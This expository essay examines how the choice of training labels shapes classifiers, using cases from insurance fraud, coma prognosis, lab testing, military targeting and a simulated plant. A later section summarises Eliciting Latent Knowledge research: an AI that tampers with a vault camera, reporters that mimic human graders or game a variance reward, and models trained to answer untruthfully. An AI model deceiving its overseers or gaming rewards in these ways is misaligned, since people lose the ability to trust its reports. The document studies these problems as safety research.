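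The classifiers combined many small decision trees and ranked claims by suspicion, using 66 facts about the claim and the customer. The researchers trained them on earlier claims and tested them on later ones. They measured the share of laundering cases among the top-ranked 2%, 4% and 6% of claims, then averaged the three shares, giving double weight to the one for the top 4%. A random ranking would score about 4%.

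| Claims that the classifier learned to pick out | Average share of laundering cases found |
|---|---|
| Laundering only | 53.2% |
| Laundering, fraud and suspected fraud, as separate categories | 57.8% |
| Laundering, fraud and suspected fraud, as one category | 64.8% |

Each test period contained only 29 laundering cases, so a single case could move that period's score by more than three percentage points. The single-category version still came first in three of the four periods. In the last period, finding two-thirds of the cases, or about 19, meant checking the top 4% of claims, which was nearly 6,900.

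The larger difficulty is what the label "laundering" meant. Goldar and colleagues searched Norwegian court records in February 2026 and found no prosecution of a Fremtind customer for money laundering. They also describe three investigations that all have this label. In one, the chassis number of a sports car worth about $80,000 showed signs of tampering, and its electronics matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer claimed about $90,000 for a burglary that appeared to be staged, and the investigator did not ask for the bank statements that might have shown where the goods came from. The third concerned a $2,000 television. The customer's order confirmation looked forged but proved genuine, although the buyer was a company linked to the customer. Fremtind reported this case too, because nobody could establish whether ownership of the television had been properly transferred.

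This classifier can be said to detect claims like those that Fremtind investigated, refused and reported. We can't say it finds two-thirds of the laundering, because nobody knows how much there was. A launderer whom nobody suspected is labelled "legitimate" in the data, so flagging that person's claim would count as an error. If the category were "suspicious enough to report", the labels would be fine, because that category, like reasonable suspicion, is a matter of justified belief.

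You can detect late labels by counting how many of the cases from one early year had a confirmed outcome after one year, two years and so on. If 10 claims in 1,000 had led to a conviction after one year and 40 after four, then three-quarters of the eventual convictions are probably still missing from last year's claims. At Fremtind the count was zero after as long as six years, so waiting may not help. Simulation avoids the wait because the program that generates the cases also determines their correct labels. Östman and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial bank accounts this way, 1,850 of them involved in laundering. But such data can only test a classifier on the schemes the simulation's designers thought of.

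### Outcomes that the decision altered

Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest are in a coma, and doctors must judge whether they will ever wake. If the doctors see no hope, most families agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. A developer who wants to predict recovery needs to know whether the patient would have woken with continued treatment, and the death, though accurately recorded, is no evidence about that. Labelling it "no recovery" assumes that the doctors were right. A classifier trained on such labels partly learns to predict when doctors give up, and its pessimistic predictions could lead to more withdrawals and more deaths that seem to confirm them.

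The dates can reveal the problem. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 cardiac arrest patients at one American hospital. A quarter of those who lost life support because of a poor neurological outlook lost it within 37 hours of the arrest. Half of those who recovered took longer than 47 hours to wake. The patients who lost life support were much sicker on average, so this does not prove that any of them would have woken, but some had less time than other patients needed to wake.

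A simpler test is whether the record would have been the same if the decision had gone the other way. The truck would have contained pipes whether or not the officer ordered the strike, but the patient's death depended on the withdrawal.

### Outcomes that nobody can know

Nobody can know whether a patient who died after withdrawal of life support would otherwise have recovered, so Elmer and colleagues asked 38 international experts to estimate it. The 1,431 cases also included deaths from organ failure or a second arrest. At least three experts reviewed each case, and each gave a probability of recovery on a seven-step scale. In 36% of cases, all the reviewers put the probability below 1%, a level at which doctors often consider withdrawal. In 16%, they all put it at 1% or more, and in the other 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

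These estimates are unblinded belief labels. The experts knew that the patients had died, even though one of the researchers was Fischhoff, who ran the early experiments on hindsight bias. The team also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered and hid their outcomes, and the experts typically rated these patients as more likely than not to recover. That result is reassuring about the hopeful cases, but it cannot show whether an estimate of "below 1%" was right.

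Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tested how much the choice of label matters. Their data covered 2,676 patients, 1,026 with known outcomes and 1,650 who had died after life support was withdrawn. They handled the unknown outcomes in ten ways, trained a model on each version and compared the results. Five of the ten are shown here.

| How the researchers handled the unknown outcomes | AUROC on patients with known outcomes | Share of patients with unknown outcomes given a 1% chance or less |
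|---|---|---|
| Assume that every withdrawal was right | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Leave those patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use every expert's estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most hopeful expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The ten models were indistinguishable on patients with known outcomes. Among the other patients, the share that a doctor using a 1% threshold would consider hopeless ranged from more than half to almost none, depending on the model. For 323 patients, at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, with 74 patients in the top third for one model and the bottom third for another, so the disagreement can't be explained just by some models giving lower chances to everyone.

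Researchers can also use this experiment to detect the problem, by filling in the unknown labels in several defensible ways, training a model on each version and comparing the models' predictions on the unknown cases. If the predictions agree, the choice of labels hardly matters, but if they differ this much, a good score on the known cases is no reason to trust any of the models.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that fitting the experts' estimates more closely can make a model's probabilities less accurate on known cases. On a similar group of patients, they compared a model trained only on known outcomes with one pushed hard towards the estimates. The two had almost the same AUROC on known cases, 0.882 and 0.884. The average gap between the model's probability and the experts'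 was 0.410 for the first model and 0.053 for the second. But the Brier score on known cases, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.116 for the first and 0.407 for the second, worse than the 0.25 from giving every patient a 50% chance. The second model gave nearly everyone a poor chance of recovery, including people who in fact recovered.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers instead predict something knowable, such as how experts judged similar cases. This replaces the hindsight label with a belief label, which seems like the honest choice when the hindsight label cannot exist.

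### Several labels for one blood sample

Some facts are knowable in principle, but in practice people can only infer them, and their inferences improve with time. Fluid from a drip that gets into a blood sample can make the patient's chloride look too high and the potassium and calcium too low. *Establishing Ground Truth Labels*, an online guide to machine learning in clinical laboratories, compares five ways to label such samples. These include using the comment a technician attached at the time, a later review by experts, and a model that also uses the patient's next sample. If the values jumped and then went back to normal, contamination is a likely explanation.

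The technicians' comments missed many samples that the other methods identified. The model given the next sample agreed most closely with the experts. The guide uses that model's output as the truth because expert review of every sample would cost too much and experts also make mistakes.

A technician who wrote no comment may have done nothing wrong, since the next sample did not exist yet. A comment records what one technician noticed, which may be less than a careful technician could have concluded, so it is not a reasonableness label either.

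### What to store with each label

Each hindsight label should come with its source, date, and confidence level, and a note on whether the decision could have changed the outcome.

| Case and label | Source | Date | Confidence | Could the decision have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's truck: "civilian" | Pipes in the wreckage | Months after the strike | High | No, though the strike could have destroyed the evidence |
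| Television claim: "laundering" | The insurer's investigators | Day of the report | Low | Partly: refusing the claim stops any laundering through the payout |
| Refused loan: "unknown" | None | None | None | Yes: without a loan there is nothing to repay |
| Coma patient: "died" | Hospital record | Day of death | High for the death, none for the chance of recovery | Yes |
| Blood sample: "contaminated" | Model using the next sample | After the next sample | Moderate | Possibly, if a doctor treated the false result before the next sample |

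A label's source has to be specific. In the laboratory guide's program, a sample counts as contaminated under "expert review" only if calcium also fell and glucose rose by less than 100, which the name doesn't reveal. Dates matter because labelling habits change. Fremtind's staff used their code for unproven fraud more often over the years, so a rise in that label doesn't necessarily mean fraud rose. The date also shows when a label is provisional, as any label from the unfinished military inquiry into the Minab strike would be.

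Confidence in a label should not depend only on how sure the labeller claims to be. The experts in Elmer and colleagues' study typically said they were "very certain", yet they disagreed about the 1% threshold in nearly half the cases. As with reasonableness labels, it is better to store each person's answer.

If the decision could have changed the outcome, the label describes only what happened under that decision. An estimate of what would have happened otherwise belongs in a separate field for belief labels, and "unknown" must be an allowed answer. For the dataset as a whole, Schoeffer and colleagues recommend reporting how the developers constructed the labels, why they chose that method, what assumptions it requires, whether those assumptions can be verified, and which choices were arbitrary.

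### Keeping later facts out of the inputs

The classifier's inputs, the facts it receives about each case, need a separate check. They must not include later facts, even though a hindsight label should use them, because the classifier will not have those facts in use. Including them is called leakage, and it makes the classifier look better in tests than it is. For example, a patient's next blood sample can help to label today's sample, but a classifier that has to warn the technician today cannot use it.

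Goldar and colleagues used only facts available immediately after a customer registered a claim. They kept one claim per customer so that the same person could not appear in both the training and the test data. They also left out customers whom Fremtind had reported without a suspicious claim, partly because an investigation can leave traces in a customer's other records. The inputs were free of later facts, but the labels still recorded suspicion.

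Leaks are often less obvious than a second blood sample. For example, an insurer's database might count a customer's phone calls about a claim until the claim closes. Investigated claims stay open longer and collect more calls, so a classifier can learn to detect investigations that have already begun. Developers can check for this by finding out when each input last changed, rebuilding the inputs from a copy of the database saved on the day of the decision, and testing the classifier again. If its score drops sharply, the classifier was probably relying on facts that nobody had at the time of the decision.

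## What a classifier learns from each kind of label

A classifier can receive the same inputs for a barracks and a school. It then has to give both the same answer, and training pushes that answer towards the average label of all the buildings with those inputs. With hindsight labels, the average is the share of those buildings that were military. With reasonableness labels, it is the share that a reasonable person would have called military, which can be very different.

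### Proper losses

Training reaches that average only with a suitable loss, the penalty a classifier incurs for each answer. A loss is proper if answering with the true probability minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other answer does. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the Brier score as an example, which is the squared difference between the classifier's probability and the label.

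Suppose 300 buildings look alike to the classifier, and 180 of them (60%) are military. If the classifier gives each building a probability q of being military, its average Brier penalty is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which simplifies to 0.24 + (q − 0.6)². This penalty is lowest at q = 0.6, the true share. The absolute difference between probability and label is not a proper penalty. Its average is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a classifier trained on it would give all 300 buildings a probability of 1 of being military.

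Meteorologists and economists used proper losses to judge forecasters, who do best under these losses by stating what they really believe. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that the same property makes these losses suitable for training, because a lower average penalty means probabilities closer to the true ones. A proper loss alone doesn't guarantee that the estimates converge on the true probabilities, and *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) relies on further assumptions to prove that they do. In practice, the classifier needs enough examples, and enough flexibility to give different probabilities to different kinds of building.

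### A thousand buildings

Suppose an army has labels for 1,000 buildings in three groups, and the classifier cannot tell the buildings within a group apart. Group A is 200 fenced compounds with radio masts, group B is 300 large sheds beside a main road, and group C is 500 houses. The army's standard allows people to treat a building as military only if the probability that it is military is at least 0.9. Assume for now that all the army's assessors know the true share of military buildings in each group and apply the standard exactly.

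| Group | Buildings | Military | Learned from hindsight labels | Learned from reasonableness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 190 (95%) | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 180 (60%) | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 500 | 20 (4%) | 0.04 | 0 |

The army can change the threshold later if it uses a classifier trained on the hindsight column. For example, a threshold of 0.5 selects groups A and B if the army wants a list of buildings to photograph again. A classifier trained on the reasonableness column can't produce that list because no threshold separates B from C, even though a shed in B is 15 times as likely to be military as a house in C. The army would have to send 800 buildings back to its assessors to get it. Nobody could infer from the verdicts that the standard was 0.9 either, because a standard of 0.7 would have produced the same labels.

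Real assessors disagree, and their disagreement preserves some of the lost information. If 85 in 100 assessors say yes to the compounds in A, 20 to the sheds in B and none to the houses in C, a classifier trained on individual verdicts learns 0.85, 0.20 and 0, so it can now tell B from C. But 0.85 is the chance that an assessor would say yes, which depends on the assessors' own thresholds. The chance that a compound is military is still 0.95. A developer who confuses the two and applies the 0.9 standard to the output will reject group A, in effect applying the standard twice.

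Replacing the individual verdicts with a majority vote distorts even the probability of a yes that a classifier learns. When 60% of assessors would say yes to a case, a classifier trained on the majorities of five-person panels learns 0.68, and one trained on panels of 25 learns about 0.85, so its apparent confidence depends on the panel size. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed this effect mathematically and found it in experiments. Classifiers trained on majority votes were badly calibrated, while those trained on every label were better calibrated and made fewer mistakes. Calibration here means agreement with the labellers, so a classifier trained on every verdict learns how often assessors say yes, which still isn't how often the building is military.

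### When the model has evidence that the labellers lacked

New satellite images of group A show that 12 of the 200 compounds have a playground. Nine of those 12 are civilian. The developers add whether a compound has a playground to the classifier's inputs and retrain it on the labels they already have.

With hindsight labels, the classifier learns that a compound with a playground is military with probability 3/12 = 0.25, and that one without a playground is military with probability 187/188, or about 0.995. It therefore doesn't classify the 12 compounds with playgrounds as military, and it assigns a higher probability to the other 188. Twelve is a small sample, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.53, is far below the standard of 0.9.

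The old reasonableness labels are 1 for all 200 compounds, because the assessors had never seen a playground. The classifier learns from them that a playground makes no difference, and it keeps outputting 1. Each of those labels was correct for the file the assessors had. A developer who trained a classifier on verdicts from people who saw only the Minab school's database entry would likewise teach it to ignore the sports field.

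New verdicts from assessors who have the fresh images would solve this, but the work would have to be repeated every time the evidence improves. The hindsight labels need no revision, because they record what each building was, regardless of which images assessors had. Old belief labels have the same weakness as old verdicts. Assessors without the fresh images would have written 0.95 for every compound, so the classifier would have learned to output 0.95 whether or not a compound had a playground.

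### When the labellers know more than the model

Suppose assessors of the sheds in group B also had reports from local informants, which the classifier never receives. For 150 of the sheds the reports raise the probability of "military" to 0.96, and for the other 150 they lower it to 0.24. The overall share of military sheds is still 60%.

Under the 0.9 standard, the assessors say yes to the first 150 sheds and no to the rest. The classifier's inputs don't distinguish the two groups, so it learns 0.5 for every shed. That number is the share of files in which informants happened to supply enough evidence to meet the standard. It is hard to use because it is neither the probability that a shed is military nor the verdict of a reasonable person with only the classifier's inputs, who would say no every time.

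Belief labels avoid the problem because averaging probabilities, unlike averaging verdicts, does not distort them. The average of 0.96 and 0.24 is 0.60, the same value the classifier would have learned from hindsight labels. A project whose labellers see more information than its model does should therefore collect their probabilities, even if it also needs their verdicts.

### Why correct belief labels are less noisy

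The match in that example holds generally. Let Y be 1 if the building is military and 0 if it is not. Let I be everything the labeller knows, and let b be the correct belief on that information, the probability that Y = 1 given I. The classifier sees only X, which is part of I. Averaging the beliefs over all the files that share the same X gives

E[b | X] = E[E[Y | I] | X] = E[Y | X].

The last expression is the average hindsight label, so with a proper loss, both kinds of label train the classifier toward the same target. The derivation doesn't apply to the playgrounds because the classifier could see something the assessors could not, so X was not part of I.

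The labels differ in how much they scatter around the target. A standard result splits the variance of the hindsight label into two parts:

Var(Y | X) = Var(b | X) + E[b(1 − b) | X].

The variance of a belief label includes only Var(b | X), which comes from differences between one labeller's file and another. It excludes b(1 − b), the variance from luck that remains after the labeller has read the file. For the sheds in group B, hindsight labels have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Belief labels of 0.96 and 0.24 each lie 0.36 from the average, so their variance is 0.36² ≈ 0.13. It therefore takes about 185 hindsight labels to estimate the 0.60 as precisely as 100 belief labels. If the labellers had no informants and knew only the classifier's inputs, every correct belief label would be exactly 0.60, and one label would be enough to learn that value.

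Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization, after C. R. Rao and David Blackwell. Replacing a noisy quantity with its average, given what one knows, leaves the target unchanged and cannot increase the variance. The variance falls most where the evidence is unclear, by 0.25 at b = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at b = 0.99.

*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) applies the argument to the costs of actions in a simulated chemical plant. A group of sensor readings has stopped changing, either because a network link failed or because the module that digitizes the readings froze. A hindsight label records what an action, such as repairing the link, costs under the cause that occurred. A belief label records the action's average cost across simulations of both causes, weighted by the probability of each cause. If the causes are equally likely and a repair costs 0 points under one and 100 under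 the other, its hindsight label is 0 or 100 at random, while its belief label is always 50. Using the belief label therefore removes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100² = 2,500 from the repair's labels.

The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct and that the simulated loss from an action under each possible cause doesn't depend on which cause is the true one. The second assumption is easy to state for a simulator that can rerun history. Nobody can rerun an air strike, so belief labels about the losses from real decisions have to come from judgement or similar cases.

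Hindsight labels have the same average only if they record a score for every action. If a developer keeps only the name of the action that was best in hindsight, the model learns something different. In Jackson's example of the three drugs, score relief at 0.8, a cure at 1 and death at −100. A model trained on the scores learns 0.8 for the safe drug and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 for each of the others, so it recommends the safe one. Labels that record only the best drug never name the safe one, because one of the other two is always a cure. In the chemical plant, such labels would rarely name tracing the link, because someone who already knows the cause rarely gains anything by investigating.

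### When the belief is wrong

This argument assumes that the labellers' probabilities are right on average. Suppose they write 0.75 for every shed in group B when the true rate is 0.6. The classifier then learns 0.75, an error of 0.15. The typical error of an average of n hindsight labels is √(0.24/n), which drops below 0.15 once n reaches 11. The average of 11 hindsight labels will therefore probably be closer to the true rate than the average of any number of belief labels that share this mistake.

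Labellers' errors mostly cancel out if they go in both directions for reasons unconnected with the classifier's inputs. But if labellers overestimate the chance that every building with a radio mast is military, the classifier will learn that bias, because it can see the masts. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for squared loss and linear models. They show that a labeller's value depends on the errors that survive training, so ranking labellers by their raw errors can be badly misleading. They also show that identifying those errors in advance requires some clean labels, because unlabelled data is not enough. Even a project that relies on belief labels should therefore verify a random sample of buildings and check how many of those labelled 0.75 were military.

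The same trade-off appears in distillation, where one model, the teacher, labels the training data for another, the student. The teacher supplies soft labels, such as "70% cat, 25% fox, 5% dog", instead of the ordinary label "cat". Soft labels often produce better students, which for years nobody could fully explain. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation based on variance. It proves that when the teacher's labels are the true probabilities, the student's training objective has the same average as with ordinary labels and no more variance. In a test on artificial data, where the true probabilities could be calculated, students trained on soft labels were clearly more accurate when they had few examples, and the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

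Real teachers are imperfect, and Menon and colleagues derived a limit on the resulting error. One part of the limit shrinks as the training set grows, but the other part doesn't, because it depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones. This second part explains the old puzzle of why a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. The researchers trained image classifiers of increasing depth and used each one to teach the same small student. Deeper teachers chose the right category more often, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

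For human labellers, this suggests choosing people whose probabilities are well calibrated over people who are most often right. An expert who writes 0.99 for everything they believe may almost always be right and still provide little more information than yes-or-no labels would. Menon and colleagues add that a soft label should mainly reflect how much outcomes vary among similar cases, rather than the teacher's own ignorance. An assessor may write 0.5 because half of such sheds are military or because they have no idea, and a classifier cannot tell which, so the instructions to labellers should allow "don't know" as a separate answer.

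### Learning the truth or learning what people would say

In the playground example, developers had chosen the wrong labels for the job. But a classifier can end up predicting people's conclusions even when everybody wanted it to report facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan the system might carry out. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense have predicted the tampering too.

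The developers want to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still in place. They add a second part, called the reporter, and train it on the answers of people who have watched the video and seen the plan. Training could produce a direct translator, which puts into words what the predictor has worked out, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the same video. As long as people answer correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training, so the labels don't favour the translator. If people make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake.

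For reasonableness labels, the developer should want a human simulator, because these labels record what a person could have concluded. The danger is that somebody will read its output "military" as a statement about the building. For hindsight labels, a human simulator is a failure, but this shows only in cases where the evidence misled people, as with the farmer's irrigation pipes, or didn't suggest an answer, as with the rockets found on a hunch. A dataset builder who cleans up the data by dropping cases where the verdict and the facts disagree removes the examples that could distinguish a translator from a simulator.

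Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the people or programs that grade the answers make mistakes with a learnable pattern, every system that scores as well as possible in all circumstances will simulate the grader. Even if grading is perfect during training, a training method that has no preference between equally capable systems may still produce the simulator if the graders would make mistakes on some other set of cases. One of their examples is a model that learns to spot faulty code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the model could learn either "this code is faulty" or "the engineer would call this code faulty", and the two differ on faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

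The theorems still allow for a solution, because a training method may favor some reporters over others. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer to situations that look the same on video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would earn this reward without answering more truthfully. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers a person would find plausible.

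Other researchers have tried to read the knowledge directly from a model's internal numbers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make a particular kind of error when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the first digit of Bob's sums was one too high. The paper then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal numbers for Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training. The models' internal numbers evidently still encoded the right answer when the models gave the wrong one.

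*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, human labellers were right 60% of the time. The method reached 80%, as good as training on the true answers, while a model prompted with the human labels did worse. But the method did no better than chance at predicting the researchers' undisclosed preference for poems that mention the sun. A model may have learned a good deal about what makes a building military, but an army's threshold for doubt is more like the researchers' preference, which people have to specify.

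These methods did worse in later tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which some other feature stood out more than truth. On a dataset of political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the question was about factual correctness. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training cases had the same answer, which is normal in searches for rare threats, and when some questions had no definite answer. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges, although the tests used Llama 3.1 models, which are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

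A more modest idea is to tell the model how good each label is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check users' answers to one-digit sums while rewarding it, to varying degrees, for agreeing with wrong ones. Each question came with a note of how easily the grader could be swayed. After training, they asked for the answers that a grader who could not be swayed would reward, a setting absent from training. The model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without the notes, but the method failed in three of nine runs. Anyone who has stored each label's source and what the labeller could see could try this with buildings, by giving the model that record during training and then asking for the label that an on-site inspection would produce. Nobody seems to have tested this on legal categories.

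### Probability from facts, threshold from the law

The example of the buildings suggests a two-part design. A classifier trained on hindsight labels with a strictly proper loss estimates the probability that the category applies. People then decide, outside the classifier, what probability threshold to use for each purpose. If a lawyer favors a stricter reading of "doubt" than the one in the army's current manual, they can raise the threshold from 0.9 to 0.97 in an afternoon, and everybody can see the change.

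*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) describes a similar separation at Facebook. It argues that fairness concerns should change how people use a system's predictions, not the predictions themselves, because distorted predictions are less useful for everyone. Policy staff choose the trade-off between kinds of error, and engineers measure whether the system achieves it. The team also uses a method from psychology to infer the hidden thresholds that human labellers apply to different groups. This method needs a source of truth for comparison. Suppose hindsight labels show that a panel said yes to buildings in the north at a probability of 0.8 or more, but to buildings in the south only at 0.95 or more. A classifier trained on the panel's verdicts would learn both thresholds without anyone noticing. With the two-part design, somebody has to choose one threshold or defend the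 difference.

The design can also help assessors judge past decisions, despite the ban on hindsight. A classifier trained on hindsight labels from many cases, but given only decision-time information as input, estimates how probable the category was on that information. The outcome of the present case is not an input, so it cannot affect the estimate. An assessor can compare the estimate with the lowest threshold that a reasonable commander could have held. The inputs have to match the information available to the person on trial. A classifier given the fresh images would assign a compound with a playground a probability of 0.25, but that estimate is no basis for criticizing an officer who could not have obtained those images.

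The simplest way to get a probability from a large language model classifier is to ask for one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared such answers with the belief inferred from many of a model's responses to the same case. The single stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance for the best models, but was a much poorer summary of that belief for weaker ones. A stated probability can accurately report a mistaken belief, so it needs to be checked against verified cases, as a person's does.

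### Where the two-part design fails

The probability is only as good as the hindsight labels used to train the classifier. If the army inspects only the buildings it strikes, the classifier will be distorted in the same way as the heart models trained on tested patients. When outcomes are missing for whole kinds of cases, blinded belief labels are probably the better source, even though the labelers may share the same mistakes.

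Probabilities also go out of date. If the enemy moves out of half of its compounds in group A, the true share falls from 95% to 47.5%, but the classifier still outputs 0.95 and every compound still clears the threshold. Reasonableness labels don't prevent this either, but a numerical threshold can make people trust an old estimate more than they should. The calibration check has to use recent cases from the area where the army will use the system.

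Verdicts can have an advantage when a classifier is too simple to represent the true probabilities. In Cheng and colleagues' model, using every label improves the dividing line between yes and no faster than using majority votes if the classifier's assumptions about the labellers are right. With 16 labellers per case, the variance falls to roughly a sixteenth with every label and a quarter with majority votes. If the assumptions are wrong, extra labellers hardly help a classifier that uses every label, but one that uses majority votes still improves at the slower rate. Verdicts may therefore work better for someone who needs a single, fixed dividing line and doubts the classifier's assumptions.

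A probability threshold can also fail for legal reasons, because several targeting rules require something other than a given probability. A commander who skipped an easy check has breached the duty to verify even if the probability that the target is military is 0.99, and on Dill's reading the law sets no minimum probability for attacks on objects. A court might also require evidence about the particular building, beyond the fact that it has a fence and a radio mast and that 95% of 200 other buildings with those features were military.

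Finally, some categories, such as "reasonable suspicion", have no fact for the hindsight label to record. A developer who wants to predict reasonable suspicion has to train on verdicts from people who saw the officer's file. The developer also has to store each verdict separately and replace the verdicts when the courts change the standard.

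## Experiments that trained on different kinds of label

Few researchers have trained the same model on the same cases with different kinds of label. The closest experiments involve a simulated chemical plant, dress codes and pet rules, shopping advice, and forecasting, so applying their results to military targets or police stops takes some care.

### Simulated faults in a chemical plant

Mohammadi Ruzbahani compared hindsight labels with belief labels in the simulated plant described earlier, where a failed network link and a frozen module produce the same stuck readings. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the fault correctly 97% of the time. After a wrong repair, the plant keeps running on old readings and may drift into an emergency shutdown, which carries a 100-point penalty. The dataset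 has 9,908 decisions, each with 4 to 35 possible actions.

To produce a hindsight label, the simulator saves the state of the plant when the decision is made, tries one action, applies a fixed set of rules for the next three hours, and adds up the costs. It repeats this four times with different random noise and averages the results. Every run uses the true cause.

Computing a belief label also requires the cost of the action under the other cause, so the simulator reruns the whole incident with the other fault, using the same random numbers and repeating the operator's actions at the same moments. The module fault has to start 1.8 seconds earlier than the link fault because its effect reaches the controller one step later. Without that shift, 26% of the sensor summaries differed in one example, and the two histories would no longer have looked alike. The simulator also tries every action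 in the second history, then weights each action's two costs by the probability of each cause given what the operator has seen. If the evidence has already ruled out the other cause, the belief label equals the hindsight label.

A simplified example shows why hindsight labels almost never favour gathering evidence. Suppose the link is at fault with probability 0.7 and the module with probability 0.3. The right repair carries a penalty of 2 points, a wrong repair carries 100, and a trace carries 0.2 and always finds the fault. Whichever part is at fault, the hindsight label is 2 for fixing it at once and 2.2 for tracing first, so tracing loses. The belief labels are 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 100 = 31.4 for repairing the link, 70.6 for replacing the module, and 2.2 for tracing first, so tracing is best.

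Mohammadi Ruzbahani built two sets of incidents. The natural set follows the simulator's ordinary mix of faults. The stress set has more incidents in which the right repair matters, and about half of them lack a backup channel for the readings. Under hindsight labels, gathering evidence was the best choice in 1.1% of all natural decisions and 1.3% of all stress decisions, and in less than 2% of the ambiguous decisions. Under belief labels, it was best in 15.5% of the ambiguous natural decisions, 23.0% of the ambiguous stress decisions, and 33.1% of the ambiguous stress decisions without a backup channel.

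To see whether this affected training, Mohammadi Ruzbahani trained a model made of many small decision trees on each set of labels. The model predicts the cost of every action and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Its regret is the cost of the action it picked minus the cost of the best action available.

| Test decisions | Change in regret from training on belief labels | 95% interval |
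|---|---|---|
| Natural set, all 784 | −0.02 (−2%) | −0.10 to +0.05 |
| Stress set, all 1,200 | −0.25 (−11%) | −0.51 to −0.04 |
| Stress set, ambiguous, with a backup channel (348) | +0.09 (+3%) | −0.14 to +0.37 |
| Stress set, ambiguous, no backup channel (378) | −0.93 (−27%) | −1.75 to −0.32 |

Belief labels helped where the evidence was ambiguous and a mistake had serious consequences. They made no clear difference where a backup channel existed, perhaps because the fixed rules switch to that channel after the first action, which limits the damage.

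The advantage in the hardest cases doesn't depend on the choice of scoring labels. The table measures regret with belief labels, which might seem to favour the model trained on them, but with hindsight labels the gain in those cases was still statistically significant, at 0.92 points. On the whole stress set, the gain with hindsight labels was 0.24 points and no longer significant. A neural network trained on the two kinds of label showed a smaller gain on the stress set, 0.14 points, which was not significant.

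The probabilities behind these belief labels came from the simulator's own rules, whereas a real panel would have to estimate them. Mohammadi Ruzbahani therefore distorted them on purpose. Halving or doubling the weight of the evidence, or shifting the prior odds by a factor of about 2.7, never made belief labels significantly worse than hindsight labels across all decisions. But "hard" labels did worse. These take the cause that the evidence favours and record the costs as if that cause were certain. They raised regret above that of hindsight labels by 0.59 points on the stress set and 0.38 on the natural set. (With hindsight scoring, the differences had the same sign but were not significant.)

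The simplified example suggests why. Over ten such incidents, the hindsight labels for repairing the link would typically be 2 seven times and 100 three times, which averages 31.4. The hard label would be 2 all ten times. The noise in the hindsight labels averages out, but the error in the hard labels doesn't, because they are all too low. A project introduces the same kind of error if its panel gives a truck a 0.7 probability of being military and somebody then enters "military" as a fact.

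The study covers only one pair of look-alike faults, and nobody in the simulation forges evidence, as an enemy would. The fixed rules don't use a human operator's reports, so asking the operator never came out as the best choice, although it might be in a real plant. Only 116 of the 784 natural test decisions affected the probability of a shutdown, so the lack of a gain on that test is weak evidence that belief labels make no difference in ordinary conditions.

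### Asking about the facts or about the rule

The labels in the chemical plant are costs, but Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) studied yes-or-no verdicts in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three features, any one of which was a violation. A dog broke the pet code, for example, if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

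For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people label each one in each condition. One group saw no rule and said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers then worked out whether the rule was broken. Another group read the rule and said whether the image or comment violated it. The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two procedures should logically agree. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments but between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Of the meals that divided the first group, 63% got significantly different answers under the two procedures.

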